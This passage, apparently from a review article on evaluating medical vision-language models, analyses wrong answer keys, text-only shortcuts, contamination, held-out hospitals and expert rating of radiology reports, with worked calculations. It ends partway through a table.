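A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 five-option questions have a wrong answer key, and that three models answer the questions independently and without images. If each model picks the true answer 45% of the time and spreads its remaining answers evenly across the other four options, it will match a wrong key only 13.75% of the time.

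| | Before filtering | Chance that all three models miss the key | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right key | 900 | 0.55³ = 16.6% | 150 |
| Wrong key | 100 | 0.8625³ = 64.2% | 64 |
| Share with a wrong key | 10% | | 30% |

In this example, the filter removes about 79% of the questions, close to what Asadi and colleagues observed, and triples the share of wrong answer keys among those that remain. A perfect reader could then score only about 70%. If the three models always gave the same answers, the share of wrong keys would rise only to 15%, but the filter would remove just 42% of the questions, far fewer than in the actual study.

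Filtering should therefore raise the share of wrong answer keys in any set that has some. But the below-chance score is not good evidence that this happened in MicroVQA. With 240 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 15.4% runs from about 11% to 21%, so GPT-5.1 may not have been below chance. The filter also kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had got wrong without the image, so whenever adding the image didn't change its answer, it was marked wrong again, even if every key was right.

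Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence with MedQA-MM, a subset of 1,000 questions chosen from 4,432 in MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the medical part of MMMU. They selected questions that seemed difficult and dependent on the image, and removed or repaired those with shortcuts.

| What the models received | Accuracy on the subset |
|---|---|
| Image, question text and options | 26.59% |
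| Image and options | 28.47% |
| Question text and options | 5.21% |
| Options only | 12.33% |

The three source sets have chance levels between 20% and 26%. A score of 5.21% from the text alone is so far below this that the models must have been choosing particular wrong options or failing to give usable answers. Question selection can produce this result by keeping sound questions whose text suggests a plausible diagnosis that only the image rules out, or bad questions whose text suggests the true diagnosis but whose answer key is wrong.

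Accuracy with everything supplied was barely above chance, and slightly lower than without the question text. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the text had misled a model in each of 300 errors, and it found 32 such cases. Three medical experts reviewed 100 of the 300 and agreed with it on 92, so misleading text explains some errors but probably not most.

In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of 70 errors.

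| Main cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Fault in the question or data | 29 |
| Reasoning, or combining the evidence | 21 |
| Misreading the image | 15 |
| Form of the response, or scoring | 3 |
| Shortcut or fixation on one clue | 2 |

Faults in the question or data were the largest group, at 41%. The models got 73% of the subset's questions wrong, so if the same proportion held for all their errors, about 30% of the questions would be faulty. That would match the calculation above, but it may be a coincidence. The sample was small, the category covers more than wrong answer keys, and Wang and colleagues don't extend the proportions to the whole subset.

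They also don't report how common such faults were before the filtering, so the 29 errors can't show that filtering made them more common. To find out, experts would have to check the answer keys for random samples of the removed and remaining questions, without knowing which questions had been removed.

Until someone does this, a low score on a filtered set is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to read the image or disagreed with an incorrect answer key. A test maker can instead keep all the questions and publish the scores with and without images side by side. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting scores for four versions of each test: the full question, the text without the image, the image with only the options, and the options alone.

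## What private data and held-out institutions can catch

Test makers who worry about contamination often withhold some data from the models and call it "held out". The term covers three arrangements, which catch different faults.

| What the tester holds back | What it can expose | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same set | Memorized questions and answers | The hospital, the generator and the style of the questions |
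| Private data from one hospital | Memorized items, and familiarity with a public image collection | That hospital's scanners, patients and reporting style |
| Data from a hospital that played no part in building the model | Dependence on one hospital's scanners, patients or reporting style | The generator's habits, if the same generator writes the questions |

None of these arrangements corrects a wrong answer key or a question whose wording gives away the answer. At UCSF, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 80.8% of the report-derived questions about a group of brain scans without receiving the scans, although neither the questions nor the scans had ever been public.

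### Memorized questions and familiar images

In June, Liu and colleagues distinguished two levels of contamination. In instance-level contamination, a model's training data includes the test items themselves. In distribution-level contamination, it includes similar material from the same source, such as other scans from the same public collection. A model with only distribution-level contamination can't have memorized the answers to the test questions, but the test images or wording may resemble its training data.

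Private reports rule out instance-level contamination of the questions, but not always of the images. The main UCSF brain set pairs private reports with scans from UCSF-PDGM, a collection public since 2022, so models may have been trained on those scans.

A private set also has to stay private during testing. Liu and colleagues ran the open models on UCSF's own machines and accessed the closed ones through institutional connections that keep clinical text inside the institution. The disadvantage of a private set is that outsiders can't inspect the questions or check the answer keys.

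Release dates offer another safeguard, because a model can't have learned from the public copy of a collection released after the model was trained. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) therefore uses bedside X-rays from University Hospital Aachen, which the hospital released in April 2026, after all the public models in the comparison came out. This safeguard won't work for the next generation of models, which could train on the public X-rays.

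### Public and private brain scans from one hospital

Liu and colleagues tested whether the brain scores had been raised by images the models had already seen. They used the same pipeline to write questions about a second group of UCSF brain scans, which had never been public. Both groups come from UCSF, so differences between hospitals should matter little. The table gives accuracy with the scans, and the last column gives the difference in accuracy between the two groups when the models received no scans.

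| Questions and model | Public scans | Private scans | Difference | Difference without scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-driven, Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 49.8% | 16.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Schema-driven, GPT-5.2 | 65.1% | 46.0% | 19.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Schema-driven, MedGemma-27B | 46.9% | 47.8% | −0.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Report-derived, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% | 79.1% | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |
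| Report-derived, GPT-5.2 | 74.5% | 76.0% | −1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Report-derived, MedGemma-27B | 46.7% | 43.7% | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |

On the schema-driven questions, the two frontier models scored 17 to 19 points higher on the public scans. Most of that gap appears only when the models receive the scans, so easier wording in the public group can't explain it.

Familiarity with the public images is one possible cause of the gap, and it fits GPT-5.2 better than Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 gained 9.2 points from the public scans and lost 4.2 from the private ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 1.7 points from the public scans, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and lost 13.3 from the private ones. Most of its gap comes from the private scans lowering its score. Those scans may show different kinds of tumor or more patients who have already had surgery, or the hospital may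 have prepared the images differently. Liu and colleagues say their analysis can't separate familiarity from other differences between the two groups.

MedGemma-27B's scores hardly differed, but it scored about as well as guessing on the public schema-driven questions, so its score could hardly have dropped further. The small difference is therefore not evidence that it was unfamiliar with the public scans.

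The report-derived questions also showed no clear difference between public and private images. The models scored about as well on these questions without the scans, so the scores can't show whether the scans were familiar. Comparing public and private images is informative only for questions on which the image changes the score.

### What happened when the questions changed

In the June version of the UCSF study, MedGemma-27B's image effect on the report-derived questions about brain scans was +21.9 points. In the September version it was −0.8. Both versions used the same public collection and 480 cases, but Liu and colleagues had regenerated the questions for September so that those for the public and private scans would match, and the number of questions fell from 7,656 to 2,552.

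The calculation changed between June and September, but this is unlikely to be the reason. In June, Liu and colleagues compared accuracy with the scans on all the questions to accuracy without the scans on a sample of 2,000. In September, they used the same questions for both. The calculation changed in the same way for liver CT, where MedGemma-27B's image effect barely moved, from +29.5 to +29.1 points.

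The new questions also changed how the models compared with each other. The table shows accuracy on the report-derived brain questions with the scans.

| Model | June | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.1% | 80.9% | +12.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.5% | 75.2% | +11.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 60.0% | 67.3% | +7.3 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 52.3% | 47.4% | −4.9 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.3% | 46.6% | −14.7 points |
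| Chance level | 25.0% | 29.7% | +4.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6's lead over MedGemma-27B grew from 7 points to 34. That 27-point increase is much larger than any difference between public and private scans on report-derived questions, which was at most 3 points.

Liu and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison with mismatched questions, the image seemed to help much more on the public scans, but that this difference disappeared once the questions matched. The earlier comparison could easily have led someone to conclude that the models recognized the public images.

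The September result does not prove that the June one was wrong. The June questions may have depended more on the image, or the pictures given to the models may have changed as well. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because no run combines the old questions with the new pictures.

A tester who wants to compare two groups of images should generate both sets of questions in one run, with the same generator version, prompts, filters and number of options, and prepare the images the same way. If any of these changes later, the tester needs to run every model on the new test before comparing scores.

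### Why ReXVQA's private test set was not enough

A private test set gives little protection against patterns it shares with public questions, as the text-only model trained on ReXVQA showed. ReXVQA's public and private questions probably share many of these patterns, because Pal and colleagues describe a single pipeline for the whole set, with one version of GPT-4o and one series of prompts.

The private set would be a stronger check if its X-rays came from hospitals not in the public data. The documentation for ReXGradient, the source collection, doesn't say that they do. Zhang and colleagues state that the public part comes from 79 sites in three US health systems, but don't explain how they divided it into training, validation and test portions.

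Judging by their figures, they divided the data by patient, not by hospital. The patient counts for the three portions add up to the total of 109,487, so no patient appears in two of them. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) confirmed this for a subset of 15,000 studies. The portions also have almost the same mix of ages and average report length, as one would expect if each contained patients from the same hospitals.

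*ReXrank* (2024), which describes a leaderboard that uses the private set, counts 7,004 patients from 67 sites in that set but doesn't say whether these sites are among the 79 public ones. Pal and colleagues count 109,722 patients in the public and private data together, only 235 more than in the public data alone. If both totals are right, about 97% of the private patients also appear in the public data. But Pal and colleagues also count four health systems instead of three, so the two papers may describe different versions of the collection. Anyone relying on the private set should ask its owners whether its patients and sites overlap with the public data.

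Researchers could split the data by hospital themselves, because Zhang and colleagues give the institution's name and the scanner manufacturer for each study. Holding out a whole health system would be safer than holding out single sites, since sites in one system may share radiologists and report templates. With either split, GPT-4o would still have written all the questions.

### Changing the hospital and the generator separately

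Testers can use two hospitals and two generators to measure separately how much a model's results depend on each. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions that generator A wrote from hospital 1's reports. The tester then tests the model on four sets of new questions. The scores here are invented.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80%: only the questions are new, so a drop from the training score points to memorization | 68%: a drop from 80% points to reliance on generator A's habits |
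| Hospital 2 | 74%: a drop from 80% points to reliance on hospital 1's scanners, patients or reporting style | 66%: both have changed, which is closest to use elsewhere |

This model scores 6 points lower when the hospital changes if the questions come from generator A, but only 2 points lower if they come from generator B. The extra 4-point drop may come from patterns that appear only when generator A writes questions from hospital 1's reports.

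A drop could also mean that the new questions are harder. To check this, the tester can run a comparison model that was not trained on either hospital's data or either generator's questions. If its score falls by 6 points when generator B replaces generator A, difficulty probably explains about 6 of the 12 points the first model lost. Running all four sets again without the images would show whether the loss comes from reading the images or from using the text.

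When questions are generated from reports, their text changes at a new hospital even if the generator stays the same, because radiologists there write different reports. If a model learned to omit what one hospital's reports leave out, those omissions may also no longer match the answer key. To distinguish poor image reading from a difference in reporting style, the tester needs answers that don't come from the local reports, such as experts' outlines of tumors.

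### A brain model tested outside its own hospital

The most relevant recent evidence comes from *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which describes Neuro-VL, a vision-language model trained on more than 900,000 brain, head and neck studies from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. GPT-5 models wrote the training questions and answers from the studies' reports.

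GPT-5 models also wrote the six-option test questions, both for Michigan patients outside the training data and for two public collections with reports, MR-RATE (brain MRI) and CTRG (head CT). The public collections therefore test the models on scans from other hospitals, but with questions from the same generator. The Michigan questions are private data for GPT-5.4, while Neuro-VL was trained on data from the same hospital. The table gives the head CT results.

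| What the question asks | Neuro-VL, Michigan | Neuro-VL, CTRG | GPT-5.4, Michigan | GPT-5.4, CTRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the abnormality | 90.6% | 89.4% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Its appearance | 95.0% | 96.3% | 81.2% | 84.7% |
| The likely diagnosis | 84.6% | 85.3% | 61.1% | 64.4% |

Neuro-VL's accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points on each task outside Michigan, but this may overstate how well it transfers. GPT-5.4 did better on all three tasks there, so the CTRG questions may have been easier. Neuro-VL's lead fell from 33 points to 18 on location questions, but by only 2 or 3 points on the other two tasks.

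Some of the narrowing may have occurred because Neuro-VL was no longer tested on data from its home institution. But Neuro-VL also had little room to improve on 90.6%, and GPT-5.4 may have been familiar with CTRG, which is public. On MRI, however, GPT-5.4's location accuracy fell from 64.1% at Michigan to 51.5% on the public MR-RATE, so any benefit from public data was too small to outweigh other differences between the collections.

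Zhao and colleagues also wrote questions from diagnoses and expert outlines in other public collections, without using reports. On location questions from 17 of these MRI collections, Neuro-VL scored 91% and GPT-5.4 scored 92%. On MR-RATE, where GPT-5 models had written the questions from reports, Neuro-VL led GPT-5.4 by 30 points.

This contrast suggests that Neuro-VL may have gained from the style of its training questions. Early in development, reviewers found its answers sensitive to the wording of questions and options, and Zhao and colleagues changed the training to encourage it to describe the scans first. But the location questions based on outlines covered only scans with larger lesions, which may have been easy enough for both models to do well. Neuro-VL still led on diagnosis in all the groups without reports, so a familiar question style can't explain its whole advantage. Running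 GPT-5.4 and Neuro-VL on MR-RATE questions from another company's generator would test the effect of question style directly. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.4.

Tests on outside data don't always show how well a medical model would work at a new hospital without adjustment. Lyu and colleagues ran their main test of Prima, an earlier Michigan model for brain MRI, on 29,435 patients from the following year at the same health system. They also used outside collections, but on several of them they first fitted a new classifier to Prima's internal features, so those tests show only whether the features are useful elsewhere.

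### How scores change for other models

*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) gives three reasons why chest X-ray models get worse at new hospitals: different ways of acquiring images, different patients and different reporting conventions. Evidence on reporting conventions comes from models that write whole reports.

*Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* tested its system, without adapting it, on 800 pairs of scans from an outside group of hospitals. The system's score for medical terms and the relations between them fell from 0.384 to 0.351, or about 9%. Its BLEU-4 score, which measures exact wording, fell by a larger proportion. Wording therefore seems to vary more between hospitals than clinical content does, so a test that rewards matching phrases will exaggerate how much worse a model performs at a new hospital.

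Fan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for chest X-rays. Their system, trained on MIMIC-CXR, had a BLEU-4 score of 0.118 on that dataset and 0.110 on IU X-ray, but its CheXbert F1 for clinical labels fell from 0.483 to 0.202. On 22 examinations from a local hospital, the F1 was only 0.071, though a sample this small gives a very rough estimate.

F1 can fall just because findings are rarer, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the system read the X-rays much worse. Suppose a model detects a finding in 80% of the patients who have it and correctly rules it out in 90% of those who don't. If 30% of patients have the finding, its F1 is 0.79. If only 3% have it, the F1 is 0.32, because false alarms far outnumber correct detections. Findings are much rarer in IU X-ray than in MIMIC-CXR, so some of the drop is to be expected even if the system read both sets equally well.

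Reporting false-positive and false-negative rates separately largely avoids this problem. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about six findings in MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray (which they call OpenI) and PadChest, a Spanish collection. For the two main models, MedGemma 4B and CheXagent 8B, they made 36 comparisons between pairs of hospitals for each kind of error. The false-positive rate differed significantly in 23 comparisons and the false-negative rate in 24.

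The two models shared only about a third of their significant differences, although they received the same images. A hospital therefore can't assume that a second model will have trouble with the same findings as the first.

Labeling may account for some of these differences. Automatic programs extracted the labels from the reports, using different rules for each collection. In MIMIC-CXR, 79% of MedGemma's readable answers had no definite label to compare with, so Yu and colleagues left them out, while every readable answer in the other two collections had one. They therefore describe their results as agreement with local labels, not as clinical accuracy.

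They also examined how a hospital could estimate a model's reliability from 25 to 200 local labels. One method starts from the model's record at other hospitals and updates it with local results:

estimated agreement = (y + α) / (n + α + β)

Here n is the number of local answers checked for a finding, y is the number that agree with the local labels, and α and β represent results from elsewhere. If α is 8 and β is 2, the starting estimate is 80%. If 4 of 10 local answers then agree, the estimate falls to (4 + 8) / (10 + 10), or 60%.

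Yu and colleagues compared the methods by Brier score, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities (lower is better). This method scored 0.0853, almost the same as a simple model fitted only to the local labels (0.0855). A procedure that automatically chose among seven methods based on their performance at the other hospitals scored 0.1083, so performance elsewhere was a poor guide to which method would work best at a new hospital.

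The ranges around the estimates were also too narrow. They should have contained the actual number of agreements 95% of the time, but did so only 87% of the time, and less often at the hardest hospital. Yu and colleagues conclude that a hospital has to measure agreement again for each site and each way of asking the model the questions.

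## What expert review and rating can catch

Test makers need experts to judge whether an answer key is right, because testing on private data or held-out hospitals can't establish that. Experts can check the questions, answer them to provide a human baseline, or rate what the models write.

### Checking the questions

What a reviewer can find depends on what the reviewer has to look at.

| The reviewer has | Faults the reviewer can find | Faults that stay hidden |
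|---|---|---|
| The question only | A stem that gives away the answer; two options that mean the same thing | Wrong facts about the patient |
| The question and the report | A key that contradicts the report; a finding that the report never mentions | The radiologist's own mistakes; findings too faint to see |
| The question and the image | A key that the image doesn't support | Detail that the model's smaller copy of the image has lost |

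Pal and colleagues revised their prompts for ReXVQA after finding faults in up to a quarter of the draft questions they first reviewed. They reported that experts later compared 200 questions with the X-rays and found one mismatch, which came from a discrepancy in the source data. A reader study with 300 questions then found two errors.

These are good results, but small samples leave room for many faults in the full set. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the fault rate at which a sample would contain so few faults only 2.5% of the time. For one fault in 200, it is the value of p that solves this equation:

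(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ = 0.025

The answer is 2.75%. The table applies both intervals to ReXVQA's private test, which has 41,007 questions.

| Check | Faults found | 95% interval | Faulty questions in the private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the X-ray | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 0.01% to 2.75% | 5 to 1,130 |
| Reader study | 2 in 300 (0.7%) | 0.08% to 2.39% | 33 to 980 |

Even 1,130 faulty questions would not change which model came first. MedGemma scored 83.24% on the private test, and the runner-up, Janus-Pro-7B, scored 66.56%. But Janus-Pro-7B, Qwen2.5-VL, Eagle2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed one another at intervals of only about one point. With so many questions, the margin of error for each score is about half a point, so those gaps look solid. A fault rate of 2% could still reverse them if the faults happened to favor one model. (All of these models are old, and newer ones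 exist.)

The intervals account for sampling error, but not for faults that reviewers overlook. Participants in a reader study are asked to answer the questions, so someone who finds two defensible options may pick one without reporting the problem. A reviewer who can see the key may also accept it too easily. The three residents in the reader study chose something other than the key on 23% to 34% of questions, while the experts who compared questions with X-rays objected to 0.5%. Much of that difference may come from the residents' mistakes, but the check would be more convincing if reviewers answered each question before seeing the key.

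### Three residents and MedGemma

A much bolder claim comes from the same reader study, in which Pal and colleagues had three radiology residents answer questions on 200 randomly sampled cases and compared them with eight models. The table shows results for the residents and the two best models. All the percentages match whole numbers out of 198, so two questions seem to be missing from the scoring.

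| Reader | Accuracy | Correct out of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 83.84% | 166 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77.78% | 154 |
| Resident 3 | 77.27% | 153 |
| Resident 2 | 69.70% | 138 |
| Resident 1 | 65.66% | 130 |

The results don't support Pal and colleagues' claim that this is the first time AI has consistently exceeded expert human evaluation in reading chest X-rays.

The study compared MedGemma with only three residents, who are physicians still training to become radiologists, and with no fully trained radiologists. The residents' scores span almost 12 points, nearly twice MedGemma's lead over the best of them, so a fourth reader might well have beaten the model.

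MedGemma answered 13 more questions correctly than Resident 3. Whether that could be luck depends on how many questions only one of the two got right. If their mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 62 such questions, and the p-value would be about 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard. If they tended to miss the same questions, the same lead would be stronger evidence. MedGemma's lead over the other two residents is too large to be luck.

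The answer key may also favor MedGemma over the residents. Residents lose points when they correctly identify a finding that the report omits. MedGemma's training included chest X-rays and other radiology images, so it may have learned which findings radiologists usually mention.

Pal and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means agreement no better than chance. Between residents and models, it was typically 0.3 to 0.5. They suggest that the models may reach their answers by different diagnostic pathways. However, unrelated mistakes alone would produce similar numbers. Assuming that answers are spread evenly over the four options, MedGemma and Resident 3 would agree on 66% of questions just from their separate accuracies:

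- both right: 0.838 × 0.773 = 64.8%
- both wrong with the same option: 0.162 × 0.227 × 1/3 = 1.2%

Chance agreement is 25%, so kappa would be (66 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 0.55. For MedGemma and Resident 1 it would be about 0.43.

The same calculation predicts kappas of only 0.3 to 0.4 among the residents. Pal and colleagues describe the residents' agreement as strong, so the actual kappas were presumably higher, which would mean the residents tended to miss the same questions. Those questions may be hard, or their answer keys may not match the X-rays. A radiologist could find out which by rereading the X-rays for every question that all three residents missed.

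The most serious problem is that a model can beat the residents on these questions using only the text, without looking at an X-ray. The residents averaged 70.9%, and Asadi and colleagues' text-only model beat that average by more than 10%. Whether that means 10 percentage points or a tenth of the average, the model's score was at least about 78%, slightly above the best resident's.

ReXVQA's results by question type also suggest that models get some answers from the text. On questions about which finding is absent, the general-purpose models Eagle2 (86.3%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (85.7%) did slightly better than MedGemma (85.0%). On questions about which finding is present, Eagle2 scored only 53.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.2%, while MedGemma scored 85.2%. One explanation is that a model can often guess the absent finding from the options. Guessing is a weaker explanation for MedGemma's large lead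 on questions about present findings, which may reflect real skill at reading X-rays.

In the study, MedGemma, a small 2025 model, matched these answer keys more often than three residents did. Testing MedGemma and residents on the same 198 questions without the X-rays would show how much of their scores came from the text. Any new study should also include MedGemma 1.5, which Google has since released.

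Another kind of human baseline is the pass mark of a professional examination. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of part of the examination for Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists in the UK. Harrison.Rad 1, an earlier model from the company Harrison.ai, scored 51.4 out of 60, while every other model scored below 50%. Only 40% to 59% of human candidates pass the real examination on their first attempt. The examination sets a more demanding standard than three residents do, but the candidates and the models answered different questions, and Harrison.ai reported the result for its own model.

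### Rating reports without knowing who wrote them

Experts can also judge a model's free text directly, without answer options or an answer key. In a blind rating, they don't know which model or person wrote each text. Published studies of this kind mostly concern whole reports.

Yuan and colleagues had six board-certified radiologists, each with at least six years' experience, rank four reports per case. The radiologists could see the image and judged factual accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. They ranked reports from the team's own model, ClinFusion, first when it could use outside tools and second when it worked alone, ahead of those from Gemini 3 Flash and another medical model, Hulu-Med.

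The radiologists' average agreement, a Kendall's W of 0.665, was well above the 0.17 or so expected from random rankings, so they clearly shared some standards. But agreement varied widely across cases, with a standard deviation of 0.275. In a case one standard deviation below the average, W is 0.39, which means that any two radiologists' rankings are only weakly related.

A ranking also can't show whether any of the reports is good enough to use, because the best of four poor reports would still come first. Yuan and colleagues built two of the four systems and chose the competitors, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

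*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* rated each report on fixed scales instead. Three thoracic radiologists, one to four years past their specialist training, looked at the X-rays of 478 emergency patients and judged six reports on each patient. Models wrote five of the reports, and the radiologist or resident on duty wrote the sixth. The raters used RADPEER, a scoring system that the American College of Radiology developed for radiologists to review one another's work. Its worst grade, 3b, means an unacceptable miss that matters clinically.

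| Who wrote the report | Median length in words | Graded 3b | Acceptable with at most minor edits | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 71.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 63.7% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 41.1% | 88.0% |

MedGemma, which beat the residents on ReXVQA, did slightly worse here than the physicians on duty. The tasks and patients differ, but this is another reason to doubt that its ReXVQA score means it reads images better than a radiologist does.

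AIRead's lead is large, and the study also supports it with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reports. Every patient had a chest CT on the same day. Judged against these CTs, AIRead's reports identified 68.3% of pleural effusions and correctly left out the finding in 92.0% of patients without one. The physicians' reports identified 43.1% of effusions and correctly left out the finding in 97.5% of patients without one. AIRead therefore found many more effusions but also raised more false alarms.

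The results still warrant caution. The December 2025 preprint of *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* discloses that its two senior authors are the chief technical officer and the medical director of Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead. Both own shares in the company. According to the disclosure, an author with no ties to the company handled and analyzed the data alone. The three raters were also authors.

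The blinding was also imperfect, because a report's length could reveal its source. A 275-word report from MedGemma is easy to tell from a Korean radiologist's five-word one. AIRead's short reports were closest to the style the raters were used to. The raters also judged all six reports on a patient in a single session, so if one report mentioned a faint nodule, they might have marked down the others for missing it. This would hurt very short reports most.

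The physicians may also have performed worse than they normally would, because a strike by residents during part of the study left board-certified radiologists covering the emergency department on top of their usual work. On the other hand, some may have finished their reports after seeing the CT.

A third study had readers at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital. According to Mall and colleagues, every reader preferred Harrison.Rad 1 to the other models, choosing it in 39.2% to 66.5% of cases. The strength of this preference varied a great deal between readers. They chose Gemini 2.5 least often, in 5.7% to 9.4% of cases. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but this summary comes from the company that makes the preferred model and gives no measure of agreement.

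Mall and colleagues also report a less favorable result from a 2025 evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, with 113 participants and 117 cases. Raters found 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

Raters therefore found radiologists' own reports unsatisfactory about a fifth of the time in that evaluation and a quarter of the time in the emergency study. Without the human reports, a reader might take 65.4% to mean that a third of the model's reports were worse than a radiologist's. Including human reports among the models' shows how strict the raters are and provides a baseline, as chance level does for a multiple-choice score.

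### How the wording of the rating changes the result

The definition of "acceptable" can change the comparison. In another study of chest X-ray reports, raters found 88.4% of the AI's reports acceptable, a rate similar to the radiologists', according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). But fewer of the AI's reports than the radiologists' were acceptable without revision. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, the AI was more likely to detect abnormalities that needed attention (81.2% against 59.4%) and less likely to recognize their absence (81% against 93.6%). Most of the radiologists surveyed did not think the AI was reliable enough to replace their own reports.

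Google's developers found a similar effect with MedGemma. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts rated 68% of its reports on normal X-rays and 49% of those on abnormal ones as at least as good as the original reports. Yet they thought 81% of all its reports would lead to clinical decisions at least as good. This figure can be higher because a report can be worse than the original without changing what happens to the patient.

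Studies define "hallucination" even less consistently. In the emergency study it meant information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, so an invented pneumothorax would count as an error but not as a hallucination. Yuan and colleagues' raters judged accuracy by how few hallucinated findings a report contained. Hallucination rates from different studies therefore shouldn't be compared.

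Expert ratings also depend on what the raters compare the report with. In *DobicVLM* (Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and two other physicians in Nigeria rated generated reports on 69 X-rays against the original radiologist's report, so true findings that the original omits are again a problem. They found the impression (the report's conclusion) acceptable 27.2% of the time for the team's own model and 26.3% for MedGemma, the model it started from. A gap of 0.9 points on 69 cases is far too small to show an improvement. The team says the cost of expert reviewers limited the sample.

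### Why fluent explanations can mislead

Raters often read a model's explanation along with its answer, and a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study with ten readers at Seoul National University Hospital. Better reasoning from a language model made the readers more likely to take its advice when it was right, but could also lead them to rely on it when it was wrong. The researchers think expertise may protect against this.

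Explanations are a particular problem for tests of image reading because models can write them without seeing an image, as Asadi and colleagues' text-only model did. A rater who reads that "the right lower lobe shows patchy consolidation" can check the statement against the X-ray, but can't check whether the model based it on the X-ray.

In the emergency study, thoracic radiologists rated Lingshu's language among the clearest but also gave it the most 3b grades. It is somewhat reassuring that clear writing did not keep them from finding errors. They could see the X-ray and scored clarity separately from accuracy, so raters with less expertise or no image might do worse.

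The three raters agreed poorly on clarity, and one consistently gave lower marks to MedGemma's long lists. Those lists seem to have helped MedGemma on RADPEER, though, because the scale mainly penalizes misses and a report that lists every possibility rarely misses one. In a 26-year-old man with a large pneumothorax, for example, MedGemma described the obviously collapsed lung as a mass or tumor, infection, fluid or consolidation.

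Raters can limit these effects by writing down their own reading of the image before they open the model's text. They can then mark each of the model's findings as right or wrong, and list any it left out, before giving an overall grade.

### Patterns that no single question shows

Expert reviewers found almost nothing wrong with ReXVQA's final questions, yet a text-only model beat the residents on the test. Both results can be correct, because each question can be clear, medically sound and true to the X-ray even if the problem is how often a correct answer such as "pneumothorax" recurs across the test.

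The options can contain much of this information. Wang and colleagues trained their model to guess the answer from the options, simple facts about them, and the name of the question set. It scored 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%, and 51.7% on the *JAMA* questions, where chance is about 25%. These questions came from physicians' teaching cases and a leading medical journal, so expert authors don't prevent such patterns either.

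A program can easily find patterns in answer length by counting. In the pathology set WSI-Bench, the correct answer is the longest of four options in 49% of questions. A program that measures the options would need only about 30 questions for an 80% chance of showing that this is more than the expected 25%. An expert could read the same 30 questions and approve every one. If the correct answer were longest in 30% of questions, the program would need about 600 questions, which it could still check in less than a second.

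Once experts know what to look for, they can guess the answers from the options alone and explain their guesses, which might reveal patterns nobody has thought to count. They can also judge whether a pattern is a fault or just reflects how common a disease is.

### Where to spend the reviewers' time

At VQA-RAD's pace of about a minute per question, one pass through ReXVQA's private test would take 683 hours, and careful comparison with the X-rays would probably take longer. A random sample is much cheaper. The number of questions needed is about:

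n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected fault rate and d is the margin of error. To measure a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, reviewers need to check 1,825 questions, which takes about 30 hours at one minute per question.

A purely random sample tells them little about rare types of question. Only 179 of the 41,007 questions ask for a measurement, so about eight would appear in a sample of 1,825. Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a chosen number from each type. Pal and colleagues planned to review equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. The overall fault rate then has to be a weighted average:

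overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃

W is each group's share of the full set, and p is the fault rate found in that group. If 60% of questions are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, with fault rates of 1%, 2% and 9%, the weighted rate is 2.1%. Pooling equal samples from the three groups would give 4%, almost twice as much.

Reviewing a sample of questions measures how many answer keys are wrong but leaves most of the wrong keys uncorrected. To correct them, reviewers can focus on questions where a good model's answer differs from the key. Suppose 500 of 10,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and a model picks the true answer 85% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other three options.

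| | Questions | Model disagrees with the key | Model agrees with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right key | 9,500 | 1,425 | 8,075 |
| Wrong key | 500 | 475 | 25 |

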